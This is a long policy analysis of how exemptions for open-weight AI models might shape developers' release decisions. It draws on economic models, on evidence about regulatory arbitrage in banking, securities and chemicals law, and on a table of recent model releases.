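In the simplest version of the model, a developer and a product company each add safety and share revenue that rises with their combined safety. Suppose each unit of safety earns 2, the firms split the revenue evenly, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the amount it adds.

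| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Product company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Product company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 for the product | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 for the developer's model, 1.2 for the product | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

When only the product company has to meet a standard, the developer can stop investing in safety and leave that company to make up the difference. A standard of 0.8 therefore lowers the final safety from 1.0 to 0.8. Setting suitable standards for both firms makes the product safer and both firms richer, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues also let the firms bargain over the split and find that regulating only the product company lowers safety in a wide range of cases.

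Regulating the product company alone can reduce the developer's safety investment only if the developer would have invested without regulation. In this model, a developer that publishes weights and earns nothing from the products built on them has no financial reason to invest. Such regulation can't reduce its investment, but nothing else encourages it to invest either. The argument for giving open developers some duties of their own is therefore at least as strong, provided they can carry them out before release.

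*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers making an AI model's provider liable for accidents. In one case, the provider raises its access fees to cover the liability, and neither safety investment nor any firm's profit changes. An open-weight developer can't recover its costs this way from people who download the model for free, so liability would cost it more than it would cost a closed competitor. This supports the complaint that the same duties can burden open-weight developers more.

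### Adding misuse to the model

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes the harm that Qiu and colleagues leave out. It compares hosted access, early access for selected defenders followed by open release, immediate open release with safeguards, and immediate open release with few restrictions. The comparison counts the benefits of access, the harm from misuse, and a one-time loss because nobody can recall released weights.

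The value of withholding a model depends on how quickly people can get a substitute. In Commey's baseline, well-resourced attackers take about 1.05 years on average to steal, copy or find a comparable model, and defenders take about 1.43 years. After one year, 39 percent of the attackers would still lack a substitute, compared with 50 percent of the defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it adds more to the defenders' capability than to the attackers'.

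This doesn't settle the case for release, because less skilled attackers may have no substitute and would gain the model's full capability. In Commey's model, safeguards that skilled users can remove still deter some of these attackers.

In Commey's baseline, early access for defenders followed by open release does best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards, and hosted access comes third. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards is best in 44 percent, early access in 31 percent, hosted access in 18 percent and release with few restrictions in 7 percent. These shares aren't probabilities, and narrowing or widening the ranges of the assumptions moves the share for hosted access between 8 and 32 percent.

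*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) also models the timing of release. In its model, a laboratory commits to a plan before attackers and defenders respond. The results depend on five measures of AI capability that can't be observed directly, so the paper relies on elicited estimates. Commey's model has a similar problem, because nobody has measured how long attackers and defenders take to get substitutes.

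A developer's own interests are a poor guide to whether a model should be open or closed. Commey notes that a company may keep a model closed to protect its subscriptions even when release would help defenders more than attackers. Another may publish a model to undercut a competitor even though misuse harms other people. An exemption makes publication more profitable for both companies, so it corrects the first company's decision but makes the second company's worse.

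## What finance shows about rules that depend on legal form

In formal models, a developer releases its weights when an exemption saves it more than exclusive control would earn, but nobody has measured both amounts for an AI company. Economists have measured similar responses in finance, where regulators have long applied different rules to activities that differ mainly in legal form. They study cases where a rule changed for some firms or products but not for comparable ones. If the two groups behave differently afterward, the rule change is the likely cause.

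### Bank conduits before 2007

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. In the early 2000s, a bank with $1 billion of ordinary loans needed roughly $80 million of capital. Capital costs more than borrowed money, so banks looked for ways to hold assets that required less of it.

One way was to set up a conduit, a separate company that bought assets such as mortgages and bonds backed by loans. The assets typically lasted three to five years, but the conduit paid for them by selling commercial paper, a form of debt that usually fell due within 30 days. It had to keep selling new paper to repay the old. Investors thought the paper was safe because the bank guaranteed it.

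*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) explains that the capital charge depended on the type of guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the bank promised to repay investors whatever happened to the assets, and it needed as much capital as if it held the assets itself. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to repay investors only if the assets were not in default. US regulators assumed that a liquidity guarantee covered temporary cash shortages, not credit losses. They required no capital for it at first, and a tenth of the full charge from 2004.

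In practice, the two guarantees protected investors almost equally well. Banks wrote the contracts so that assets counted as in default only after an event such as a rating agency downgrading them below investment grade. Downgrades usually come slowly, so investors whose paper fell due within weeks could get their money out first.

Acharya and colleagues estimate that avoiding the full charge saved a bank about 0.4% of a conduit's assets a year. The few banks that reported their conduit revenue earned only about 0.1%. On $1 billion of assets, a bank would have earned $1 million in fees and paid $4 million for capital under the full charge, so conduits were worth running only because of the lighter charge.

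Other evidence points to the capital rules. Conduits stopped growing in late 2001, when the US body that sets accounting standards began to review them, and started growing again in late 2004, after bank regulators made the lighter charge permanent. Commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. Mortgage companies and specialist finance firms, which had looser capital rules, didn't increase their use of these guarantees.

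Banks with less equity relative to their assets made more use of liquidity guarantees but not of credit guarantees, which saved no capital. If these banks had simply liked conduits as investments, they should also have used more credit guarantees. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduits as for assets on a bank's own books, and their banks sponsored no conduits. This is consistent with the comparisons between banks and between guarantees, though two countries alone would be weak evidence.

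In August 2007 investors worried about US mortgages stopped buying new paper from the conduits. The amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December, and the banks had to honour their guarantees. No conduit with a liquidity or credit guarantee had defaulted by the end of 2008. There were no public figures for most conduits, so the loss estimates assume that the assets lost 5 to 15 percent of their value. On that assumption, sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion, including $52 billion to $154 billion at commercial banks, while outside investors lost only $2 billion to $5 billion.

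This was regulatory arbitrage in the strict sense, since the banks changed the legal form and kept the risk. They did so even though they stood to bear the losses. Sachsen Landesbank, a German bank with $1.3 billion of capital, sponsored conduits with $12.5 billion of paper and needed a bailout eight days after the crisis began. AI developers may have less reason to be careful than the banks had, because much of the harm from misuse of published weights would fall on other people.

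### Mortgages from lenders outside the banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators tightened the rules for banks, but many of the new rules didn't apply to mortgage lenders that take no deposits, known as shadow banks. These lenders' share of new US home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, according to *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018).

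National totals can't separate the effect of regulation from that of online lending, which was growing at the same time. The 2018 paper therefore compared local markets where banks were more and less exposed to four new burdens:

- higher capital requirements
- stricter treatment of the right to collect payments on a mortgage for a fee
- lawsuits over earlier mortgages
- a change of supervisor, after the government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision

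In all four comparisons, banks reduced their lending more where their regulatory burden had grown more, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. Using a model of the mortgage market, the paper estimates that regulation accounted for about 60 percent of the shadow banks' growth and technology for about 30 percent. This split depends on the model's assumptions, so it is weaker evidence than the local comparisons. Online lenders charged 14 to 16 basis points more than other shadow banks, which suggests their customers were paying for convenience.

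Most of this shift happened because banks lent less and borrowers went to companies that were already outside the rules, so no bank had to change its legal form. An AI exemption could work the same way. If duties made closed models more expensive or slower to reach the market, customers could switch to existing open models. The use of open models would then rise even if no developer changed how it releases its own, so a count of new open releases wouldn't measure the effect.

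The 2018 paper measured who made the loans but not whether the shift made the financial system more dangerous, so it provides no evidence of harm like the conduits' losses. Shadow banks also can't fully replace banks, because they have no deposits and must sell most of the loans they make. In a later paper, once titled *The Limits of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues find that disruptions to the market for those loans affect lending much more than changes in capital requirements do. Open-weight developers that depend on outside money, such as funding from a parent company's cloud business, could be similarly vulnerable to losing it.

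### Money funds and the 2016 reform

A money market fund takes cash from companies and savers and invests it in short-term debt. Investors can normally withdraw a dollar for every dollar they put in, so they treat their shares much like cash. Prime funds lend to banks and companies, while government funds hold mainly government debt. In 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, one prime fund could no longer repay investors in full. Investors then rushed to withdraw from other prime funds until the government intervened, according to the investment firm Capital Advisors, quoted by Crane Data, which tracks these funds.

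The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a reform in 2014 that took effect in October 2016. Prime funds had to set up a system of fees and temporary blocks on withdrawals. Prime funds for institutions also had to let their share price move with the value of their assets. The reform did not affect government funds.

Cipriani and La Spada (2017), in *Investors' appetite for money-like assets*, compared prime funds with government funds, and shares for institutions with shares for ordinary savers. They estimate that savers would accept a yield 20 basis points lower to keep an investment that worked like cash, and that institutions would accept 28 basis points lower. At that rate, a company with $100 million to invest would have given up about $280,000 a year. The higher figure for institutions makes sense, because the reform changed their funds more. They also report that more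 than $1 trillion moved from prime to government funds.

The researchers compared the shift with earlier episodes, such as the 2008 run, and concluded that it wasn't a simple flight to safety by investors who thought prime funds had become riskier. An earlier version of the paper, written with Philip Mulder and quoted by Crane Data, found that investors moved especially into the riskier type of government fund. They moved in anticipation of the new rules, so a study of only the period after October 2016 would have missed much of the response.

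The reform also made the two types of fund less interchangeable. The elasticity of substitution between institutional prime and government funds, which measures how readily investors switch when relative yields change, fell from 0.50 to 0.11. Regulation can therefore change how well an exempt product substitutes for a regulated one. For example, if customers came to see the US government's review of closed models as a seal of approval, cautious ones might no longer accept an open model as a substitute.

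The shift was partly what regulators wanted. Government funds are less exposed to the kind of run that began in 2008, so investors who moved into them also reduced that risk. The shift also left prime funds with less to lend to the banks and companies that had borrowed from them.

A move into an exempt class therefore doesn't always mean the rule has failed. A government that wants more open models might welcome developers publishing weights to gain an exemption. But to defend the exemption as regulators could defend the money-fund reform, the government would have to show that publishing weights reduces the risk the rule addresses. The EU Act's recitals don't give that justification.

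### Private and public offerings of securities

Securities law is the closest parallel to AI rules that depend on how a model is released, because a company's duties depend on how it offers its shares and to whom. A US company that sells shares to the public must register them with the SEC and keep publishing information about its business. It can avoid registration by selling privately to "accredited" investors, such as institutions and people who earn more than $200,000 a year. However, the AI exemptions reduce a developer's duties when it releases a model to everyone, rather than to a restricted group.

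In October 1996 the National Securities Markets Improvement Act made private sales of securities easier. Before the Act, a private company had to comply with the securities laws of every state where it had an investor. In some states, officials could block an offering they didn't consider "fair, just and equitable". The Act removed these state requirements for private sales under a federal exemption called Rule 506. It also let venture capital funds, which invest in start-ups, accept more than 100 investors without registering or disclosing their holdings.

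*The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (Ewens and Farre-Mensa, 2019) compares late-stage start-ups with early-stage ones between 1994 and 1998. Late-stage start-ups had more to gain from the Act because they need more money than local investors can usually supply. After it passed, the probability that a late-stage funding round included an investor from another state rose by 4.1 percentage points relative to early-stage rounds.

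The internet boom was under way at the same time and might have helped late-stage companies even without the Act. But the effect was strongest where the Act changed the most, in states that hadn't already aligned their securities laws with those of other states. When Ewens and Farre-Mensa repeated their tests for nearby periods with similar growth in venture capital, all but one of the effects were statistically insignificant.

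Companies responded quickly where switching was easy. A start-up could choose Rule 506 without changing its business or its investors, and filings under the rule rose by 38 percent in the year after the Act. Filings under two similar exemptions that the Act hadn't improved did not rise comparably.

Larger changes took longer. Late-stage start-ups raised $1.3 billion privately in 1995, $7.7 billion in 2000 and $33.0 billion in 2015. The median time between a start-up's first venture funding and its stock market listing rose from about four years in the 1990s to seven. The researchers told Columbia Business School that private markets had become a "viable substitute" for public ones. Venture-backed companies made up less than 1 percent of private companies but 42 percent of US initial public offerings (IPOs) between 1990 and 2016, according to NBER's *Regulatory Changes, Private Equity Markets,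 and the Decline of IPOs*, so their choices greatly affected the stock market.

The number of IPOs has fallen sharply since its peak in 1996. Ewens and Farre-Mensa think the Act may have contributed but don't claim it caused the decline. Several commentators blamed stricter rules for public companies in the early 2000s, but the paper cites earlier studies that found small companies had begun listing less often before then. A claim that regulation drove companies away can be plausible and still get the timing wrong.

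The harm is harder to identify than with the conduits. Late-stage start-ups could still finance their growth, but the public learned less about them. When Google filed to go public in 2004, investors were surprised by how profitable it was. Secrecy about a profitable search engine mostly affects investors and competitors. It would matter more if a company were hiding what a dangerous AI model could do.

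Apart from regulation, founders also had a reason to stay private: they wanted to keep control of their companies. Ewens and Farre-Mensa found that start-ups whose founders kept more control were less likely to go public or be acquired. Private fundraising offered these founders both lighter rules and more control, whereas a developer that publishes its weights may get lighter rules but gives up control of the model.

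### When firms move, and whether AI developers would

In these cases, large shifts into the exempt form occurred when the saving was large compared with what the activity earned, the exempt form was a close substitute for the regulated one, and switching was cheap. The conduits met all three conditions. American banks also faced a separate limit on their total assets, but they could take a conduit off their books by selling outsiders notes worth about 0.1 percent of the conduit's assets. Start-ups show how much a close substitute matters. They could switch to Rule 506 at once, but for years few could put off a listing, because private investors did not yet have enough money to replace the stock market.

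Economists tend to study cases in which many firms moved, so the three conditions are more useful for judging which responses are likely than for predicting their size.

The conduits saved banks about four times what they earned in fees. Exemptions for open-weight models usually save developers less in proportion to earnings. Even if an exemption saved a developer €400,000 a year, Yew and colleagues' upper estimate for EU compliance, that would be four times the model's earnings only if the model earned just €100,000 a year. Avoiding the voluntary US review saves even less. Export controls are the main exception, because an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 can shut down a company's entire foreign business in a closed model, at least for a time.

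A bank with a conduit could keep the profits from the conduit's assets. A developer that publishes its weights lets other companies sell access to the same model, probably at a lower price. Open weights are therefore a poor substitute for closed ones unless the developer makes its money elsewhere, for example from chips or cloud computing.

Uploading the weights costs very little, but the developer can't undo it. Banks could reverse their decision, as the American bank State Street did in 2009 when it brought its conduits back onto its own books, at a loss of $3.7 billion after tax.

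An exemption is also worth less if the government might repeal it. Suppose it saves a developer €400,000 a year, with a 30 percent chance of repeal at the end of each year. The expected total saving is about €1.3 million, but a developer that publishes a model's weights to qualify permanently loses exclusive control of the model. That loss is smaller for an old model that customers are already leaving, so if exemptions do lead companies to publish weights, they are most likely to publish models near the end of their commercial life.

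Publishing weights is only one way for a developer to reduce its duties, and some of the others are easier to reverse:

| Change | What the developer may avoid | What it gives up | Can it go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a paid service to open weights | Three EU duties for smaller models, or the US review | Exclusive control of the model | No |
| From a restrictive to a permissive licence on published weights | Three EU duties for smaller models | Licence fees from commercial users | Only for later versions |
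| From a paid service to internal use | Duties that begin at release | Revenue from selling access | Yes |
| From just above 10^25 training operations to just below | The EU's systemic-risk duties | Some capability | Yes, by training a larger model |

The last change most resembles a conduit, because the developer would get nearly the same product with fewer duties, much as banks adjusted the wording of a guarantee to qualify for the lighter charge. But the Commission can still designate such a model, and bank regulators had no comparable power before 2007.

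Keeping a model for internal use is the closest equivalent to a start-up staying private. The company keeps control, can release the model later and discloses little in the meantime. Internal use is a poor substitute for release while the company depends on selling access, but it would become a better one if the company could earn more from its staff using the model than from selling access to customers. The evidence from securities is therefore a stronger reason to worry about rules that begin only at release than about exemptions for open weights.

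Spain and Portugal removed the incentive to set up conduits by requiring the same capital for both legal forms. California's SB 53 also gives open and closed models the same duties, but it is harder to use as a comparison. A Spanish bank had to follow Spain's capital rules, whereas an AI developer usually releases a model in many countries at once and has to consider all their rules when it makes a single decision about the weights. If the developer has to meet California's requirements anyway, an exemption elsewhere may save it less than its text suggests.

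## What chemicals regulation shows about exemptions by use and type

In the finance cases, business moved into whichever legal form had the lighter rules. An exempt class can also become a problem without anyone moving into it, either because the exempt use grows or because regulators drew the class before they knew how dangerous its members were. Chemicals law helps distinguish these explanations. It often exempts substances because of their type, their use or the quantity a company makes, and officials and scientists have later checked some of the results.

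### Low-volume chemicals in the United States

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical. Until 2016, the company could start production when the review period ended unless EPA had found an unreasonable risk. Since then, EPA has had to reach a decision on the chemical's risks before production can start.

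Chemicals made in small quantities have had a shorter review route since 1985. A company that makes no more than 10,000 kg a year can apply for a low-volume exemption, which EPA reviews in 30 days instead of 90, according to National Law Review's *PFAS Exemptions Eliminated*. EPA still has to conclude that the chemical "will not present an unreasonable risk", but it can't order the company to run tests under this exemption.

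A limit on quantity is a reasonable proxy for risk if the chemical breaks down. It works badly for PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals used in semiconductor manufacturing and elsewhere. Many PFAS persist in the environment, so small yearly amounts add up. EPA has granted low-volume exemptions for more than 600 PFAS. Companies could make up to about 6,000 tonnes a year under these exemptions, though actual production may be far lower.

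Another exemption covers polymers, whose molecules are usually too large for the body to absorb easily. In January 2010 EPA withdrew it from polymers containing certain fluorinated groups, because it could no longer conclude that they posed no unreasonable risk. Companies could still get low-volume exemptions for PFAS. They appear to have applied for some in 2013 and at least one in 2020, judging by the case numbers of exemptions they later gave up.

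In April 2021, EPA announced that a PFAS was unlikely to qualify for the low-volume exemption. It then reviewed eight more applications and rejected all of them. EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024), a rule published that December and in force since 17 January 2025, made PFAS ineligible. EPA now rejects any low-volume application for a PFAS without examining the chemical.

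EPA justified the rule by arguing that there is too little data on most PFAS to establish within 30 days that one is safe. It did not base the rule on a finding that all PFAS are dangerous. Companies objected that the family is too varied to treat as a single class, and the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, called the change an "unnecessary hurdle", according to Indian Chemical News' *ACC statement on TSCA new chemicals review final procedural rule* (2024). Variety would be a strong objection to a ban, but a company can still submit a new PFAS for the full review. The complaint about delay is harder to dismiss. Full reviews regularly take longer than 90 days, and EPA had a backlog of 571 submissions on 1 June 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026).

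The rule left the existing exemptions in place. EPA had already asked companies to give them up. In 2016 it targeted 82 exemptions for PFAS with long carbon chains, and companies withdrew more than half. In 2021 EPA extended the request to the rest. EPA's *PFAS Low Volume Exemption Stewardship Program*, a web page updated in September 2026, lists 58 withdrawals, less than a tenth of the total, with the most recent in March 2024. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, had predicted that few exemptions would be withdrawn, because companies faced no penalty for keeping them. In its October 2022 *Petition to revoke low-volume and low-release & low-exposure exemptions*, Earthjustice asked EPA to cancel them all. EPA has said only that it may revoke exemptions case by case.

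The evidence best supports the view that regulators defined the category before they understood the hazard, then took a long time to correct it. It is harder to show that companies deliberately reclassified products to qualify. EPA decided on each application, so companies couldn't declare their own products exempt. Some may have held production just under 10,000 kg or divided a product among several similar chemicals, but showing this would require production figures, and EPA's totals count only exemptions. Companies' reluctance to give up exemptions shows that they value them but doesn't show that they redesigned anything to get them. Ordinary growth may explain part of the total, since 600 small exemptions can accumulate over four decades without any company doing anything unusual.

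### Intermediates in the European Union

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to register the substances they make or import and to supply information about their hazards. The requirements are lighter for intermediates, which are substances used up in making other substances. A company that registers an intermediate can supply less information about the substance's properties and doesn't have to write a chemical safety report.

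The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which runs the registration system, sets out two conditions in *Companies should ensure that their registration dossiers for intermediates comply with REACH* (2011). The use must meet the legal definition of an intermediate, and companies must make or use the substance under "strictly controlled conditions". The reasoning is that a hazard matters less if the substance never reaches anyone.

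A European company claims the lighter treatment itself when it registers, unlike an American company seeking a low-volume exemption. In 2011 ECHA screened more than 400 registrations of this kind. About 86 percent seemed to lack enough information to show that the conditions were met, according to European Rubber Journal's *EChA says dossiers on intermediates need to be checked* (2011). Some of those substances may still have qualified, because a company could run a well-sealed plant and describe it poorly.

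ECHA asked companies to correct their registrations and threatened to refer them to national authorities if they didn't respond. The threat covered 118 registrations by 46 companies, according to The Rose Sheet's *ECHA Targets Noncompliant Intermediate Registrants For Enforcement*. National inspectors began examining files and visiting sites in June 2012. ECHA reported that they found one severe breach, in which a company was not keeping the substance under strictly controlled conditions. In other cases they asked for more information, which the companies often had on site.

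A later check suggests that the problem extended beyond one company. In a project that reported in 2020, authorities from 28 countries inspected registrations, including those for intermediates, and found a breach of at least one registration duty for 180 of 1,193 substances, or 15 percent, according to Indian Chemical News' *6.5 % of inspected substances miss the required registration, says ECHA* (2020). That figure covers every kind of registration. For intermediates, 80 percent of companies used strictly controlled conditions, according to a summary by the vendor APA Engineering. If that second-hand figure is right, about one company in five was claiming lighter treatment without meeting one of its two conditions.

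Of the three cases, REACH therefore provides the best evidence of wrong classification, but it doesn't show that companies reclassified substances deliberately. To establish intent, inspectors would need to show that a company knew its use didn't qualify, or that it had relabelled an ordinary substance once the lighter rules became available. The other two explanations don't fit well. The problem wasn't that companies were making more intermediates, and the conditions were supposed to prevent exposure however hazardous the substance was. ECHA warned that where companies ignored those conditions, workers and consumers might be exposed to substances whose hazards nobody had described.

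### Feedstocks under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Since 2010 it has banned all countries from producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for uses that would release them into the air. But it lets companies make CFCs as feedstocks, raw materials for other chemicals. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (2020) explains that governments expected factories to contain and destroy the CFCs. Governments assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape and that production would decline, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

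Scientists can check this assumption without entering a factory, because CFCs stay in the air for decades or centuries. In *Global increase of ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons from 2010 to 2020*, Western, Vollmer and colleagues (2023) combined air measurements with a model of how gases move through the atmosphere and found that levels and emissions of five CFCs had risen over the decade.

The feedstock exemption probably explains only part of this increase. *Countries agreed to ban ozone-depleting chemicals in the 1980s*, by Western and Laube, two of the researchers, explains that CFC-113a, CFC-114a and CFC-115 can escape when companies make other chemicals, mainly the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced CFCs in many products. The researchers found no plausible source for the other two gases, CFC-13 and CFC-112a. Emissions of all five gases from 2010 to 2020 also did little damage,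 destroying about 0.002 percent of the ozone in the stratosphere.

Bourguet and Lickley (2024) looked for the source by combining air measurements with estimates of HFC production and the known ways of making HFCs (*Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product*). They attribute about 90 percent of emissions of CFC-113 and its close variant CFC-113a between 2015 and 2019 to the production of the refrigerant HFC-134a. Combined production of HFC-134a and another refrigerant, HFC-125, grew from about 200,000 tonnes in 2004 to 500,000 tonnes in 2019, but the amounts of CFC-113 and CFC-114 that countries reported making as feedstocks fell.

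Either factories were leaking more or countries weren't reporting everything they made. Bourguet and Lickley think underreporting is more likely. They estimate that low- and middle-income countries made 63 percent of the CFC-113 and CFC-114 feedstock between 2015 and 2019. Yet only high-income countries reported any CFC-113 production from 2008 to 2019. They can't rule out higher leakage, because leakage rates vary widely between plants.

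CFC production can go unreported without anyone breaking the rules. If a factory makes a CFC and uses it up within the same integrated process, the CFC counts as an intermediate under the treaty, and nobody has to report it. A company could combine two stages of production to escape reporting, which would be deliberate reclassification, or to avoid storing and moving a gas. Bourguet and Lickley have no evidence about motives.

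The evidence for ordinary growth is stronger. A study published in April 2026 found that the use of ozone-depleting feedstocks rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 percent of the feedstock escapes, Down To Earth reported. Governments had expected to lose at most half a tonne of every 100 tonnes used in 2000. By 2024, those 100 tonnes had grown to 263, of which about 9.5 tonnes escape, 19 times as much as expected. At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

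Part of the growth came from making the gases that replaced banned chemicals, according to Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected*. The treaty therefore increased demand for a use it exempted. Susan Solomon, one of the study's researchers, called feedstocks "a bug in the system" in MIT's *Regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery*. Governments knew in 1987 that CFCs destroy ozone, but they underestimated exposure, both how much companies would make and how much would leak.

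*A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* describes how researchers detected unexpected emissions of another gas, CFC-11, between 2012 and 2017, and traced about 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, where companies had probably made the gas for uses the treaty bans. Better enforcement can address such violations, but it can't stop the harm from feedstocks that companies make and use legally.

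Governments have been slow to tighten the exemption. The EU requires companies that use feedstocks to report quantities, stocks and emissions, according to the industry association EFCTC. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's members discussed improving licensing and data reporting but couldn't agree on a decision, the Ozone Secretariat reported.

### How far the parallel holds

All three chemical exemptions are based on the assumption that little of the substance will reach people or the environment. Exemptions for open-weight models can't be based on that assumption, because developers qualify by letting anyone download the model.

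| | Low-volume chemical (US) | Intermediate (EU) | Feedstock (Montreal Protocol) | Open-source model (EU AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who first decides that it qualifies | EPA | The company | The producer | The developer |
| What should limit exposure | A cap of 10,000 kg a year | Strictly controlled conditions | Use inside a chemical plant | Nothing |
| What ending the exemption would do | Stop new production without a full review | Require full hazard information | Bring production under the ban | Restore the developer's duties, but leave copies in circulation |

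The closest AI equivalent of an intermediate is a model that a company uses only internally. Rules that begin at release don't cover such models, much as the Montreal Protocol exempted feedstocks. The ozone case shows that this kind of exemption is safe only if little gets out, and that someone has to check. A thief can copy an unreleased model's weights, or the model can affect outsiders directly, as in the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026.

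Revoking an exemption also achieves more for chemicals than for open-weight models. Companies may still use up existing stocks of a PFAS after giving up an exemption, and what they have already released remains in the environment. But every further tonne has to come from a factory, which a regulator can inspect or close, whereas anyone with a model's weights can make another copy at almost no cost. EPA took 11 years to move from narrowing the polymer exemption to turning away low-volume applications for PFAS. A similar delay with open-weight models would be worse, because every model published in the meantime would stay available.

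An exemption for open-weight models could still lapse when someone discovers a hazard, as long as it lapses before the next release. Suppose tests show that models above a certain score can carry out serious cyberattacks with little help. From then on, a developer with an unpublished model above that score would have to complete a full review before uploading it. The Commission's power to designate systemic-risk models gives the EU part of this mechanism.

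EPA's rule on PFAS suggests that regulators needn't prove danger before closing an exemption. AI regulators could deny an exemption to any class of model that evaluators can't assess properly in the time available. This would put the burden of uncertainty on developers, which is easier to defend when a release can't be reversed. It would also require a full review process that works, because a queue like EPA's could delay the excluded models indefinitely.

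Who can change the exemption also matters. EPA created the low-volume exemption by regulation and could narrow it the same way. According to Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026), a Senate discussion draft would write a modified version into the statute. That could make later changes harder. The AI Act's open-source exemption is already in the legislation, so only legislators can rewrite it.

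Audits of eligibility are easier to apply to AI. A developer that relies on the AI Act's exemption first judges for itself whether it qualifies, as a company registering an intermediate does. Officials could check much of this more easily than ECHA could, because the licence, the weights and the instructions are public. They would need company records only to check some forms of monetisation. ECHA's experience is also a reason to ask for evidence at the start. When it screened registrations on paper, it couldn't distinguish a false claim from a badly documented one, so inspectors had to visit sites. A short statement of how a model meets each condition would avoid much of that work and take a university group little effort to write.

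But checking who qualifies for an exemption can't show whether the exempt class is dangerous. Even if every feedstock producer had complied with the Montreal Protocol, the exemption would still have slowed the ozone layer's recovery. Regulators also have to keep testing whether the exempt class is as safe as they assumed, as atmospheric scientists did for feedstocks. In 2024, the NTIA recommended that the US government do this for open-weight models.

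## How developers have released models under these rules

The table lists AI developers' main release decisions since September 2024, with the rules that applied at the time. Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW-1.1 are standard licences that let people use, change and share a model with few conditions.

| Date | Model | How the developer released it | Stated reason or business context | Rules at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
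| September 2024 and April 2025 | Meta's multimodal Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 | Weights, but no rights for people and companies based in the EU | Reported concern about EU privacy law | EU AI Act in force, but not yet its duties for models |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Weights, Apache 2.0 | A lightweight model, released in the same month as the closed GPT-5 | EU duties and exemption began that month |
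| April 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark | Closed | Mainly for Meta's own products | EU exemption; California's SB 53, which has none |
| June 2026 | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | Weights, OpenMDW-1.1 | Nvidia sells chips that run open models | Same |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Hosted first, with weights promised within ten days | Moonshot was short of computing capacity | Same, plus China's rules for public services |
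| 10 August 2026 | Meta's Muse Glimmer | Weights, "permissive" licence | Spreading control of AI and competing with China | EU enforcement had begun; US review left out open models |
| 15 October 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark Open | Weights, licence with limited commercial terms | Giving everyone access to advanced models | Same, plus the voluntary White House accord |

### Leaving Europeans out of a licence

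Meta began withholding some open weights from Europeans in September 2024. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* recorded that Hugging Face's download pages for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models, which handle images as well as text, blocked visitors from the EU. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also grants no rights to the multimodal models to people domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. They can still use a product that contains one of the models.

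This territorial exclusion still allows some use of the models in Europe. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an American company can build a multimodal Llama model into a product and sell that product in Europe, and developers in its EU office can do the work. A German company can't build the same product, although its American subsidiary can.

Slator's *Llama 3.2 Launch* attributes Meta's exclusion of Europeans from the multimodal models to concerns about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That explanation fits the details better than one based on the AI Act. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to text models too, but Meta didn't exclude Europeans from those. Llama 3.2 also came out about ten months before those duties began.

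Tencent, a Chinese developer, excludes the United Kingdom and South Korea as well as the EU from its licences for Hunyuan models. The AI Act can't explain the whole list, because the UK isn't in the EU and has no comparable law. Data protection law might, since the UK kept most of the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU. Tencent may also have decided that a few markets weren't worth the legal work.

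A licence that excludes Europeans probably doesn't qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, so a company that uses one isn't trying to claim the exemption. Excluding Europeans made little difference to Meta's chances of qualifying, because Llama's licence also had special terms for products with very large numbers of users, which the Commission doesn't accept.

An exclusion reduces the developer's legal exposure but hardly reduces the risk from the model. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) notes in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* that Europeans could get the excluded Llama models through Ollama, a popular tool for running models on one's own computer.

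### Opening a model to gain an exemption

Meta is the most useful case for testing whether exemptions lead developers to open their models, because it went from open to closed and partly back in 18 months. It published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, and reviewers widely regarded the model as a failure. A year later it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta used the model mainly in its own apps and offered selected partners a private preview, which made it less accessible than rivals' paid models. The EU exemption had been available for eight months when Muse Spark launched, so either the model was too large to qualify or Meta decided that the exemption wasn't worth releasing the weights for.

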